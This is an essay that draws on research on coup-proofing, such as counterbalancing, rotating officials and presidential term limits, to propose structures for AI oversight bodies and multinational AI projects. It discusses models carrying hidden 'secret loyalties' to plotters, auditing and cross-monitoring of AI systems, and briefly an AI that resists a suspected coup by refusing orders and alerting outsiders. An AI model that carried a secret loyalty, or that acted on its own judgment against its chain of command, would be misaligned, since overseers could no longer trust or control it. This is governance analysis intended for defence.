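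In Syria the second army itself became the threat, and Asad kept power because he had other forces to counter it. He had created the Defense Companies to guard against army coups and put his brother Rifaat in command. By 1982 they had four brigades and first claim on the newest tanks. Asad fell ill in late 1983 and began to suspect that Rifaat, who had the largest force in Damascus, wanted to succeed him. On 26 February 1984 Asad's Special Forces and Republican Guard deployed in the city. The standoff lasted a month, and some religious leaders reportedly told their followers to quit Rifaat's units. On 30 March Rifaat sent his troops into Damascus in force, but he backed down after a face-to-face meeting with his brother. Asad later sent him abroad and reduced the core of the Defense Companies to a regular division on regular pay.

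**Overlapping security agencies.** Quinlivan points out that a security service can bring down a regime just by failing to do its job, whereas an army has to act against it. In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, the only security chief of Iraq's ruling party, almost succeeded in a coup despite poor organisation and little political support. The regime then created several agencies with overlapping duties. If each agency reports directly to the ruler, none can safely hide a plot that another might reveal. An AI auditor can likewise fail the public by overlooking something, so it helps to have another auditor examine the same system.

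Quinlivan argues that training regular officers well can help prevent coups, because skilled officers know how much force they would need to defeat the second army. They therefore want more units on their side, which means more messages between conspirators and more chances for someone to discover them. Training offers this protection only while plotters need other people to carry out a coup.

### What happens when a ruler adds a second force

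Quinlivan chose three regimes that had survived, so we can't tell from his cases how often the same methods fail. The methods also protected rulers, often very brutal ones, rather than the public. Erica De Bruin, a political scientist, tested counterbalancing using cases of rulers who fell as well as those who stayed in power. She drew on more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to build a dataset of 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. It records who supervised each force, how the state staffed and equipped it, and where it was deployed. These details help identify which forces could resist the army.

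*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) combines these data with sixteen case studies. It reports that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance, that these rulers do not face fewer attempts, and that an attempt becomes more likely in the year after a ruler creates a new force.

This example uses invented numbers to show how these results might combine. Suppose a ruler faces a 10% chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed, which is close to the historical rate, so the ruler has a 5% chance of falling each year. Suppose a second force cuts the success rate to 30% but doubles the chance of an attempt in its first year. The ruler's risk of falling rises to 6% that year, then drops to 3% a year. Over five years, the risk is about 17%, compared with 23% without the second force, although the country can expect slightly more coup attempts.

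**Why some soldiers resist.** A second armed force could make a coup harder to plan, because commanders of separate forces rarely meet and would attract suspicion if they did. Its soldiers might also have good reason to fight the coup, because the new rulers would probably demote them or disband their unit. *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of De Bruin's 2020 book, reports that the second explanation fits the case studies much better. Twelve of the sixteen coups failed. Sixteen cases can't settle the matter, but they fit well with Singh's account of coups, since plotters find it harder to look like certain winners when one armed group has a strong reason to hold out.

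**The type of force.** Creating a popular militia or an intelligence service raises the risk of a coup attempt in the following year. De Bruin found no statistically significant effect for presidential guards or militarised police, though that doesn't prove they are harmless. In a comparison of four countries, Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police and their rulers survived. Ghana created a presidential guard and Mali a popular militia, and soldiers overthrew Ghana's ruler in 1966 and Mali's in 1968. De Bruin thinks the type of force may matter because some cause more resentment in the army than others.

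Coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but the presence of a rival armed force makes civil war more likely. Its willingness to resist can defeat a coup, but it can also prolong the fighting. In the Dominican Republic, a coup in 1963 was bloodless, but another in 1965 turned into a civil war.

One of these results has another possible explanation. Rulers who expect a coup may be more likely to create a second force, in which case the new force would be a sign of coup risk rather than its cause. According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin acknowledges that the data can't rule this out. The same problem could make counterbalancing look worse at deterring coups than it is, since the rulers who use it most may be those most at risk.

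Other studies disagree about whether counterbalancing deters coups. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* found that it discouraged coup activity in a global sample from 1961 to 2000. Jerg Gutmann, an economist who has studied the same question, is unimpressed by its ability to prevent coups and would like to see how De Bruin's results change with different measures of counterbalancing. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) argue that the best strategy depends on who is plotting, since senior officers and lower-ranking combat officers have different motives and means.

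Albrecht, in *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, looks at Quinlivan's region, the Middle East and North Africa, from 1950 to 2013. The number of coups there fell over time, but the risk to each ruler stayed the same, even in regimes that had taken precautions. Plotters tended to strike either just after a change of ruler or when a ruler had been in office so long that people expected his rule to end. This timing may explain why coups became rarer while rulers were no safer. Coup-proofing stops one coup from quickly leading to another, and a country whose rulers last longer has fewer of the dangerous months after a handover.

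The best-supported finding is therefore that a second force makes a coup less likely to succeed. Whether it also discourages coup attempts is much less certain.

### The cost in competence

Counterbalancing also makes armies worse at fighting wars. Before the 1973 war with Israel, Egypt and Syria each received several hundred new Soviet tanks. Egypt gave them to the brigades that led its attack, while Syria gave them to the Republican Guard and two reserve divisions. As a result, the Syrian troops who broke through first, with the advantage of surprise, had older equipment. Iraq's regular army and Republican Guard coordinated so badly that the chief of staff later said the Guard had invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge.

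Talmadge (2015), in *The Dictator's Army*, traces such failures to how armies promote officers, train troops, arrange command and handle information. Effective armies promote on merit, train realistically and let field commanders make decisions. These practices also help officers plot a coup, so rulers who fear one often do the opposite. Late in the war with Iran, Saddam came to see the threats to his regime differently and relaxed his controls, and Iraqi troops fought much better. Talmadge's *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* links their poor performance in 1991 and 2003 to a return to the old practices.

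An AI oversight body could make the same mistakes. If it kept its safety researchers in separate groups to stop them conspiring, it might not notice that two small problems were part of a larger one. And if a rival country seemed close to taking the lead, its members might drop their internal checks to move faster, much as Saddam did. A body that wants to keep its checks during a race needs ones that take little time.

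### Rival overseers for AI

De Bruin's research covers traditional military coups in countries where norms against them are weaker than in the United States. It does not cover self-coups, in which people already in office illegally extend their own power. An oversight body that misused its authority over AI would often be closer to a self-coup, so there is little reason to expect De Bruin's statistics to apply. Counterweights work because people resist a takeover when they have the means to do so and expect to lose if it succeeds, and this is more likely to hold for an oversight body too.

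One way to apply this is to give training, auditing and deployment to separate bodies. The training body could change an AI system but not release it. The auditing body could inspect the system, its training data and its code, and block its release. The deployment body would run the approved copies but could not alter them. Someone who controlled only the training body could insert a secret loyalty but would have to get it past the auditors. The bodies are separate only if each has its own budget, staff and source of appointments, and no single committee controls all three.

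Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, designs part of such a structure for a US government project to build AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual tasks. Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority over decisions such as training a new model. An internal audit team would examine how the project manages risk, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Either the project's leaders or its technical staff could start an emergency pause.

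Reports of dangerous capabilities would go to the leadership, the auditors and the risk monitors. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system American agencies have used for urgent warnings since 1959. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one, and by 1979 an automated system sent each message to every recipient at once. If the project's own leaders were plotting to seize power, simultaneous delivery would matter more than speed, because they could not hold a warning back. However, the auditors and monitors would work inside the project they were checking, so they would be weaker counterweights than an outside body.

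**Auditors with equally strong models.** AI auditors need models comparable to the ones they audit to have a good chance of finding secret loyalties, just as Quinlivan's second armies needed weapons comparable to the regular army's. Forethought's proposal to share AI capabilities with several independent groups could give auditors such models. An auditor could have less compute than the developer, as a palace guard can be smaller than the army, but it would need enough to test each new system thoroughly before release. The auditor should also use at least one model from another developer, because a model from the company under audit might have the same hidden loyalty as the system it is checking.

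**Several suppliers to the military.** Forethought also wants armies to buy AI from multiple providers and to make sure that no one person directs enough military AI to stage a coup. Whether more suppliers help depends on what the honest systems do in a crisis, because, as Davidson argues, a disloyal minority could win if the rest stood aside. Suppose each supplier provides an equal share and has an independent 5% chance of having a secret loyalty to a plotter:

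| Number of suppliers | Chance that at least one is compromised | Chance that more than half are compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.1% |

Going from one AI supplier to five makes a coup about 40 times less likely if honest systems resist it, because the plotter then needs to compromise most of the suppliers. If honest systems stand aside, one compromised supplier is enough, and the same change makes a coup more than four times as likely. The 40-fold reduction also depends on the suppliers being independent, and five companies that all build on one base model might share the same hidden loyalty.

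An AI that fights back against a suspected coup could attack a lawful government by mistake. A safer version might refuse the plotters' orders, alert people outside the chain of command and deny the plotters the equipment it controls, but leave people to decide whether to use force.

### What resentment and escalation would look like

In AI, resentful people who expect to lose power to a new auditor would act before it is ready. A developer's executives might delay the auditor's access, move compute to sites it can't inspect or rush a new model through training. The most dangerous period would run from when the auditor is announced until it can do its work. By analogy with De Bruin's results, an auditor whose work resembles spying may cause more hostility than one with a public mandate and published rules, though that is only a guess.

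*Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) studies how dictators split up their security forces without provoking retaliation, and builds on research suggesting that timing is essential. The obvious time to set up an AI auditor is early, when the developer's leaders have less power to lose and weaker AI to resist with.

A dispute between an auditor and a developer could escalate into a conflict between two groups that both control powerful AI. The auditor might freeze the developer's systems, and the developer might respond by hacking the auditor or asking friendly officials to seize the auditor's offices. An auditor that can only stop systems, not retrain or command them, is less able to escalate or to take power itself. A quick appeal to a court would give both sides an alternative to fighting.

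### One national project or several

The largest question of this kind is whether a country should concentrate most or all of its frontier AI development in one project or spread it across several. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that China is already a real contender and that a national project would need speed, security and strong oversight. It proposes controls like those on nuclear weapons, so that no single person or group could use superintelligence unchecked.

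The main arguments for a single project are that it would reduce racing and improve security. Companies that fear a competitor may skip safety work, and one national project would have no domestic competitor. It could also use the government's best security. Hastings-Woodhouse cites research by RAND, a policy institute, which found that companies may need government help to stop hostile states from stealing their models. Each extra project is also another place where a serious accident could happen.

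Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds the benefits of merging projects less certain than they look. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation could slow companies without merging them. Competition can improve safety when companies examine each other's systems or publish safety research to look responsible. Combining all the compute might give the United States a larger lead over China, and so more time to be careful later. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and an American government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China might find it politically hard to slow down.

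A single project also has mixed effects on security. It has fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it is a more attractive target. Forethought expects it to protect AI better from ordinary thieves than from China, which would have the resources and a stronger motive to steal from the project.

A single project would more clearly concentrate power. It would have no domestic rivals with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct, and no commercial pressure to sell its best systems to outsiders. It would probably also work more closely with the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. The project's designers could limit this, for instance by letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, or by banning it from political lobbying. Forethought objects that a powerful project could drop such rules whenever it liked, whereas rival companies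 would not need its approval to exist. It tentatively concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good, but describes the whole question as very uncertain.

On the danger of seizure, the argument for several projects is stronger. The comparison with nuclear weapons also overlooks a difference that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, described in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026): a president can't do much with a nuclear arsenal in domestic politics, but superintelligence would be extremely useful there. A chain of command that keeps nuclear weapons safe might therefore not be enough for AI. However, having several companies gives only partial protection if they cannot inspect each other, because each could have an abusive leader and none would know what the others were planning.

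A government could also merge the projects suddenly, as the President does in *AI 2027* when a rival country comes close to catching up. Forethought advises governments to coup-proof any centralisation plan in advance. To do this, a law could require any merged project to keep at least two separate teams that have their own models and leaders and have access to each other's training records.

### AI 2040: Plan A

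*AI 2040: Plan A*, the recommended plan that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, applies mutual auditing to both companies and countries. Kokotajlo summarised it in the interview as four principles: buy time by preventing runaway AI progress, make AI research fully transparent, spread AI widely so there is no monopoly or oligopoly, and keep the changes reversible.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

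1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down existing ones. The plan estimates that they could find 98.5% of them.
2. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's inspectors can check what the other is doing.
3. Existing companies continue to train AI there, under a limit on capability that both countries raise at the same time.
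4. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything each AI does and pass anything suspicious to human monitors.

Each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified what they were doing, so there would be no single world regulator. If the deal collapsed, the countries would destroy the data centres built since it began, so that nobody could restart the race with far more compute than before.

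This is counterbalancing in the full sense, because the overseers answer to different governments, can see each other's work and have the means to resist. Research transparency would also expose anyone tampering with a model. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a METR employee, argues that it would make secret loyalties much harder to insert. But companies would have to give up enormously valuable secrets, and the METR employee expects a more limited system of outside auditors instead. Plan A puts the chance that it, or something like it, happens at 5–20%.

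The plan is weaker on how the overseers would settle disagreements. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique published the same month, notes that each country could destroy the other's compute if it accepted the loss of its own. Yet the plan has almost no procedure for deciding which kinds of AI training to forbid. In one of its examples, the outcome depends on what most nations think, weighted by their bargaining power. Nuclear deterrence relies on radar that shows clearly whether missiles are in the air, but warnings about AI would come from experts who often disagree. A country might therefore destroy its rival's data centres because of a false alarm, or use an alarm as an excuse. De Bruin found the same risk of escalation with armed counterweights, and here it would involve two nuclear powers.

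Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. He thought transparency and mutual vulnerability would still greatly improve on the present situation, even if countries handled disputes case by case. That may be true, but two rivals would probably want to know how disputes will end before making themselves so vulnerable.

Another commenter thought the overseers might collude. The commenter argued that for every plan that spreads power, there is a similar one in which the governments and companies carrying it out keep the power for themselves, and that they would have every reason to choose that version. Kokotajlo answered that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that a group of governments, some of them democratic, is much less bad than one dictator. The commenter thought that only a halt to AI progress (Plan S) would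 avoid the problem. But according to the plan's text, as quoted by hardlyworking1 in *Executive summary*, even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse into another dangerous race within a decade or so.

De Bruin's case studies suggest a partial answer to the worry about collusion. Counterweights resist a takeover when they expect to lose their position, so the best overseers are those the others would leave out of a deal. Smaller countries are in this position, but in Alexander's account they join Plan A as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would be better counterweights if they had their own inspectors and AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of mid-sized powers could build frontier models. That would be hard because, by the paper's figures, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and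 the European Union 5%.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* still tentatively calls a joint project the most desirable feasible option, though concentration of power is one of its main reservations. *AGI and World Government*, also from Forethought, proposes that a coalition of democracies run the first AGI project under an explicitly temporary arrangement, with fixed voting shares for each country. The members could check each other from inside. But if the project succeeded, there might be no outside rival strong enough to make them give up power when the arrangement ended.

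## Rotation, fixed terms and the refusal to leave office

A temporary AI project, like the one Forethought proposes for a coalition of democracies, stays temporary only if the people in charge leave on time. Rotation, which moves people out of a post on a fixed schedule regardless of performance, also depends on them leaving on time.

People often confuse rotation with other arrangements. A fixed term ends on a set date, but the holder may be able to start another one the next day. A term limit caps the number of terms one person can serve. Staggered terms end on different dates, so a body never loses all its experienced members at once. Venice used them for its six *savi grandi*, the senior magistrates who prepared the government's agenda. Each served for six months, and three of the six were replaced every three months. A purge removes people whom someone powerful wants gone, and it follows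 no schedule. When departure dates are set years ahead, members need not feel accused when they leave or worry about who will be removed next.

### What a plot loses when people move

Rotation limits what one person can build up in a post. The chair in the earlier example moved 2% of a developer's computing power to a private project each month. With a six-month term, that chair would have moved only 12%, and the next chair might have found the project in the accounts. Conspirators also have to trust each other before they say anything incriminating, and colleagues who work together for only a few months have less chance to learn who would report them. A long tenure lets an official fill an organisation with loyal followers. Sejanus commanded the Praetorian Guard for sixteen years, long enough to replace officers he distrusted.

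Authoritarian rulers frequently rotate military officers to stop them from forming close ties with their troops, according to research cited in Powell (2017), *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict*. Bausch (2018), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Inefficiencies*, argues that a ruler might rotate even a commander who has done nothing wrong, because commanders gain skill with each battle and a skilled commander is more dangerous to the ruler. Bausch tested this idea in a laboratory game. Players who could lose power in a coup rotated their commanders more often than players who could lose it only in an election or not at all. The experiment is evidence that people choose rotation when they fear a coup, but not that rotation prevents one.

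If AI replaced the accomplices, rotation would stop a plot only if the member lost access to the AI before the plot was ready.

### Evidence from rulers who moved their officials

In 1960 insiders tried to overthrow Haile Selassie, the emperor of Ethiopia. One of their leaders commanded his Imperial Guard, and the core conspirators were officials the emperor himself had promoted. The coup failed, but the emperor could not tell who else had sympathised with it. To see how the emperor responded, the political scientist Josef Woldense tracked the careers of mid- and high-level officials over 34 years. He summarises the work in *After Guinea-Bissau’s failed coup attempt, expect the government to reshuffle political elites* (Good Authority, 2022).

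Woldense found that Haile Selassie brought officials from distant provinces and foreign embassies into the ministries in the capital rather than carrying out a mass purge. These outsiders did not belong to the cliques there, so they were unlikely to have links with the conspirators and could watch their new colleagues for him. One provincial governor became a vice-minister of information, and an obscure diplomat became a commissioner and later a close adviser to the emperor. According to *What Happens When Coups Fail?* (2022), the full study, he had not relied on outsiders in this way before the coup attempt and never did so again.

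The emperor stayed in power for another fourteen years, until army officers deposed him in 1974, but nobody knows whether he would have lasted that long without the outsiders. An oversight body that discovered tampering could still follow his example and bring in security staff from another organisation, since it would not know which of its own people to trust.

A much larger study, Baturo and Olar's *Reshuffles or Dismissals?* (2026), suggests that moving officials between jobs helps rulers stay in office. It compared 402 autocrats in 109 countries between 1967 and 2020, measuring the share of cabinet members who changed jobs each year and the share who left the cabinet. An autocrat's estimated risk of losing office in a given year fell from 12% at the lowest rate of reshuffling to 4% at the highest, but rose from 6.5% at the lowest rate of dismissals to 23.5% at the highest.

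Baturo and Olar think the difference lies in what the remaining officials expect to happen to them. Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus had eight heads of the security police between 1994 and 2020. Only one retired, and the others moved to the defence ministry, the Security Council, embassies or important state companies. Officials have less reason to rebel if they expect another good job, and frequent moves give them less chance to turn a ministry into a power base.

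These results call for caution because secure rulers may simply find it easier to keep people on, although Baturo and Olar tested for this in several ways and got similar results. Reshuffling had no statistically significant effect on coup attempts, whereas dismissals made an attempt about 4.5 percentage points more likely. The study is therefore better evidence that firing people is dangerous than that moving them disrupts plots. However, dismissals did not harm a ruler's chances when they followed a failed coup.

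A more basic problem with applying this research to an oversight body is that Haile Selassie and Lukashenko moved other people between posts but kept their own. Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire reshuffled his cabinet about 60 times, and his ministers understood that they held office only by his favour. Reshuffling at one person's discretion strengthens that person. If the chair of an oversight body could decide which members dealt with audits, security or computing power, the chair could move a critic away from anything important without expelling them. A published schedule would rotate the members without giving the chair this power.

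### Lost expertise and the last months in office

Rotation makes a body somewhat less competent. Frequent changes of officers weakened Saddam Hussein's regular army. During the war with Iran he exempted the growing Republican Guard from these changes, and Powell reports that its units could then coordinate more easily. After a later prime minister, Nuri al-Maliki, replaced commanders, an American general complained that the new ones "didn't know Mosul". In 2014 as many as 30,000 Iraqi soldiers fled from about 800 Islamic State fighters. Maliki's changes were closer to a purge than to rotation, and his army had many other weaknesses, but a body loses local knowledge just as easily when its members leave on schedule.

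Rulers who fear a coup may welcome this loss of expertise. Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, argues that expertise makes officers more of a threat to the ruler, although Quinlivan thought that training officers well helped to prevent coups. An oversight body needs skilled members because they have to judge whether an AI system is safe.

New members also depend on long-serving staff. The members of Venice's councils changed constantly, but their secretaries often served for decades and knew the files. The permanent staff of an AI oversight body would have the same advantage, and so would any AI system that had read all of the body's past decisions. If the developer supplied that system, frequent rotation could increase the developer's influence. Short terms may also encourage regulatory capture, because a member who has to leave in six months is probably looking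 for another job, and the developer may be the obvious employer.

Another danger is that a member may try to seize power just before leaving office. In McMahon and Slantchev's example with the stronger enemy, the general stayed loyal because *q*(*p* − *b*) was 0.275, just below the cost of a coup, 0.30. That assumed a job worth keeping, with *b* at 0.25. If the job is about to end and *b* falls to 0.10, *q*(*p* − *b*) rises to 0.35 and the general rebels.

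Baturo and Olar describe two coups led by officials who faced dismissal. In August 1991 the head of the KGB and the Soviet prime minister tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev after learning that he was about to replace them. In July 2023 the president of Niger decided to dismiss the head of his presidential guard, who overthrew him two days later. Dismissal is more of an insult than the end of a fixed term, but someone who knows years ahead when they must leave has longer to prepare to resist.

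Designers can make a member's last months in office safer by raising *b* or by limiting what the departing member can do. A good pension would raise *b* if the member could lose it for misconduct. Ancient Athens examined its officials' conduct when their terms ended, and an oversight body could have outsiders check each departing member's logs before the pension began. The body could also bar members from approving changes to the model spec in their last month.

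Rotation is safest to introduce early. *The Coup Trap* (Brosio, 2025) cites Sudduth's argument that coup-proofing can trigger a coup if the risk is already high.

### Short terms in Venice and revolutionary Paris

Few bodies have rotated their members as strictly as Venice's Council of Ten. Venice created it as a temporary body in 1310, after nobles led by Bajamonte Tiepolo tried to overthrow the government. Its ten members served one-year terms and could not serve two in a row. Each month they chose three new heads from among themselves. The doge, who held office for life after an elaborate election, and his six councillors sat with them.

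These rules may have helped stop individuals from seizing power. No member of the Ten made himself ruler of Venice in the almost five centuries before Napoleon ended the Republic in 1797. The Ten also protected the state against its own doge, Marino Faliero, whom they executed in 1355 for plotting to make himself a prince.

However, rotation did little to limit the power of the council as a whole. Venice repeatedly renewed the Ten and eventually made the council permanent. In 1457 the Ten forced another doge, Francesco Foscari, from office, and by the sixteenth century they controlled much of Venice's secret diplomacy and finances. Each year's members left on time, but the council still entrenched its own powers because new members inherited whatever their predecessors had gained and had little reason to give it back.

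Nobles could also stay close to power without breaking the rule against consecutive terms. A group called the *zonta*, which had twenty members at first and fifteen after 1529, sat with the Ten. It was meant as a safeguard because it brought more people into important decisions, but it also gave nobles who had failed to win election to the council another way in. In 1582 the Great Council, the assembly of Venice's adult male nobles, refused to fill the *zonta*, and the Ten lost much of their authority over finance and foreign policy. The Great Council could do this because it controlled the elections. An AI oversight body would need both a schedule for changing its members and a similar outside institution to review its powers, perhaps every year.

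France's Committee of Public Safety had even shorter terms, but no rule required its members to leave. The National Convention, the revolutionary parliament, created the committee in April 1793 to direct the government during a war, and gave it power for one month at a time. In July the Convention used the monthly vote to drop Georges Danton, the committee's leading figure. But from September until the following July, it kept renewing the same twelve men, except for Hérault de Séchelles, who was guillotined in April 1794 on the same day as Danton.

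The National Convention could remove members of the Committee of Public Safety at each monthly renewal vote, but only if enough deputies dared to vote against them. France was at war, the committee had a good claim to be winning, and deputies who opposed the committee risked arrest. On 27 July 1794, a group of deputies who feared for their own lives turned on Maximilien Robespierre, the committee's best-known member, and he was guillotined the next day. The Convention then required a quarter of the committee to leave every month and barred those who left from returning for at least a month.

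An oversight body might give its chair emergency powers and require a monthly vote to renew them. The French example suggests that the vote would be weak protection if the chair could punish people who voted no. A secret ballot would help, and so would a rule that nobody can hold emergency powers for more than two months in a row. Members could then give the powers to someone else without having to accuse the chair of anything.

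### Overstaying in Rome and a blocked succession in Yugoslavia

Rome's decemvirs are the classic example of officials who refused to leave. The main account is by the historian Livy, who wrote more than four centuries later. He says that in 451 BC the Romans suspended their usual offices and the right of appeal to the people, and gave ten men a year to write down the city's laws. The ten took turns presiding and let a colleague correct their rulings. This first board finished most of the work and left on time.

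The Romans then elected another board to complete the laws. Appius Claudius, a member of the first board, presided over the election. His colleagues had given him this task hoping it would prevent him from choosing himself, but he did so anyway. The new board's members stopped hearing appeals against each other's decisions and swore to each other that they would hold no elections. Their year ended in May 449 BC, but they stayed in office. There were no tribunes to veto their orders, and no court could overrule them. They gave up power only after soldiers and ordinary citizens left the city in protest. The Romans then banned the creation of any office exempt from appeal.

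Much of this may be legend. Historians generally accept that Rome wrote down its laws, the Twelve Tables, at about this time, but many doubt the story of the tyrannical second board. Its most famous episode, in which a father kills his daughter Verginia to save her from Appius, closely resembles the older legend of Lucretia, whose death ended the monarchy. The story is therefore better evidence of what later Romans feared than of what happened in 449 BC. They thought it dangerous to suspend every other check while a temporary body did its work, because nobody could then end its term.

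Yugoslavia's collective presidency is much better documented, and its problem was slightly different. After Josip Broz Tito died in 1980, the presidency had one seat for each of the country's six republics and two provinces. The chair rotated every May, and the vote to confirm the next member in line was normally a formality. But by 1991 allies of Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, held four of the eight seats, including those of the two provinces, Kosovo and Vojvodina, which had lost most of their autonomy to Serbia but kept their votes.

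Stipe Mesić, the Croatian member of Yugoslavia's collective presidency, was due to become its chair on 15 May 1991. He needed five votes and got four, because Milošević's allies refused to support him. The term of his predecessor, Borisav Jović of Serbia, had ended, so Yugoslavia had no head of state and its army had no clear commander-in-chief. In late June Slovenia and Croatia declared independence, and fighting began in Slovenia. Mesić became chair around the start of July, after European mediators pressured Serbia, but the army largely ignored him.

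The blocked vote showed how a rotation can fail even when the outgoing member leaves, though it did not cause the break-up of Yugoslavia, which was already well under way. If a majority must confirm each successor, half the body can stop the rotation. An oversight body could avoid this by making succession automatic, so that the next member in line takes the chair on a set date unless six of ten members vote to skip them. But Mesić's experience after July suggests that even this would achieve little if the people who carried out the chair's orders would not accept the new chair.

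Rotation has depended on someone other than the officeholder to enforce it. Venice's Great Council could withhold its votes, and in Livy's account Rome's soldiers could refuse to serve. When Chile's junta dropped its idea of a rotating presidency, nobody outside the junta had the power to insist on it.

### How presidents avoid their term limits

The best figures on how often people try to outstay their terms are for presidents. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) covers 234 incumbents in 106 countries whose terms were due to expire between 2000 and 2018. About a third of those who reached the end of their term tried to stay, rising to about half outside the world's strongest democracies. Roughly two-thirds of the 60 attempts succeeded.

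Each of these presidents found a procedure that made staying in office look legal, or at least arguable, rather than simply ignoring the constitution. The last column of the table shows what a similar move might look like in an AI oversight body.

| Main strategy | Attempts | Share that succeeded | Possible equivalent in an AI body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 60% | Members vote to lengthen their own terms |
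| Install a successor they can control | 6 | 33% | A former chair keeps giving orders through a loyal replacement |
| Get courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 83% | The body's lawyers decide that an early term does not count |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 100% | The body dissolves and its members join a new one |
| Delay elections | 3 | 100% | Members postpone new appointments because of an AI emergency |

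Presidents used every strategy except amendment too rarely to judge with much confidence which works best. The total may also understate how well term limits work, because it leaves out presidents who wanted to stay but did not try because they expected to fail. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana later admitted that he was one of them. Versteeg and colleagues counted an informal proposal as an attempt only if the president took concrete steps and it led to unrest, so borderline cases required some judgement.

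Courts rarely stopped presidents from extending their time in office. Colombia's Constitutional Court blocked Álvaro Uribe's second attempt in 2010, but Niger's court tried to stop its president and failed. Courts helped in about 30% of the cases where a president managed to stay. Popular resistance was far more effective and explains most of the failed amendments. Protesters in Burkina Faso and Paraguay set fire to their legislatures. In Zambia, President Frederick Chiluba dropped a proposed amendment the day before it was due to go to parliament, after realising that it might not pass.

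Versteeg and colleagues think a term limit is easier to defend than many other rules, because anyone can count the years. China's government regularly violates the constitution's promise of free speech without changing the text, but it amended the constitution before Xi Jinping reached his two-term limit. An AI oversight body's charter should therefore give an exact date for each member's departure. A phrase such as "until the emergency has passed" would let members argue about whether the emergency was over.

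Even with a clear end date, the public will not protest when members of an AI oversight body overstay, because most people could name their president but few would know these members or when their terms ended. The charter would need to assign enforcement to specific outsiders, such as a legislature that has to approve any extension and a court that must rule within days. Courts have often helped presidents stay in office, so it would be safer if neither institution could extend a term alone.

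**Temporary or permanent exclusion.** Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to obey a limit that forces them out for one term than one that bars them for life. This fits McMahon and Slantchev's model, since the hope of returning raises *b* for someone about to leave. The break also gives their opponents time to gain strength.

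A leader who is allowed to return after a break can keep power in the meantime through a successor. Vladimir Putin had to leave Russia's presidency in 2008, governed through Dmitry Medvedev and returned in 2012. He may be an exception, since only two of the six presidents who relied mainly on a controllable successor succeeded. But the risk is a particular concern for an AI oversight body, because a former member could leave the AI secretly loyal to them and would not need an obedient human successor. Letting members return is reasonable only if someone has used their absence to audit the systems they controlled.

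### How long a term should last

AI systems can change a lot in a few months, which makes it hard to choose a term length. Suppose a new member needs four months to learn enough to question the staff's advice. A six-month term would then leave two useful months, a third of the term, while a two-year term would leave twenty, or 83%.

If a member needed nine months to find accomplices and prepare a seizure, six-month terms would interrupt the plot but two-year terms would not. If AI did most of the preparation and cut it to three months, even six-month terms would be too long, and terms short enough to interrupt the plot would end before members had learned their job. Nobody knows the true numbers, but as AI becomes more capable, preparing a plot will probably get faster while people still take months to learn a complicated job.

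Experience also loses its value faster in AI than in most fields. After two years, a member's knowledge of how to test a particular model may be useless, because the developer will have replaced the model several times. Knowledge of the developer's habits and of which staff to believe remains valuable, but a member plotting to seize power would need it too.

One option is to let the members who weigh evidence and vote serve longer terms, but pass the authority to carry out approved orders to a different person every week or two, much as the leadership of Venice's Council of Ten changed every month. A plotter with that authority would have only days to use it and would know that a successor would soon see what they had done.

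Staggered terms suit voting members. On a body of ten, for example, each member might serve twenty months, with no consecutive terms and one seat changing every two months. At any time the average member would have served about ten months. A faction of six that formed just after a change would lose its first member after about three months on average, and after ten at most. To keep its majority, it would have to recruit someone else, who might report it. Anyone who gained control of all appointments would need a year to fill six seats, but could fill all ten in a day if every term ended together.

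However, staggered terms leave some members of an old faction in place to recruit the newcomers. After a serious scandal, it may be better to replace everyone at once and accept the loss of experience.

Members will often be able to say that it is a bad time to replace them. In *AI 2027*, the Vice President objects that Congress would be too slow, and the same objection would apply to a new member who had not yet read the files. The body can weaken this excuse by choosing each successor two months early and letting them read the documents and attend meetings without voting. If a crisis comes on the day of the handover, the successor will already know most of what the departing member knows.

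### Credentials that expire

A president who overstays their term can keep giving orders as long as people obey them. An AI oversight body might instead give its orders through servers that reject orders from anyone whose term has ended. Each member would have a digital certificate containing their name, the date their term ends and the signature of the office that issued it. The servers would check the signature and the date before carrying out an order.

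If the decemvirs' colleagues and the courts did nothing, the decemvirs stayed in office. With expiring certificates, inaction leaves a member without power, because the member needs someone to issue a new one. The spikes in Hurwicz's car park similarly work without a guard brave enough to stop the driver.

The office that issues the certificates then enforces the term in practice. If it reports to the chair, the chair can renew their own certificate indefinitely. An outside institution, such as a court or an office of the legislature, would be a better issuer, and it should issue a certificate only after the appointment has been published. It should not be able to give the AI orders, or it could take the oversight body's place.

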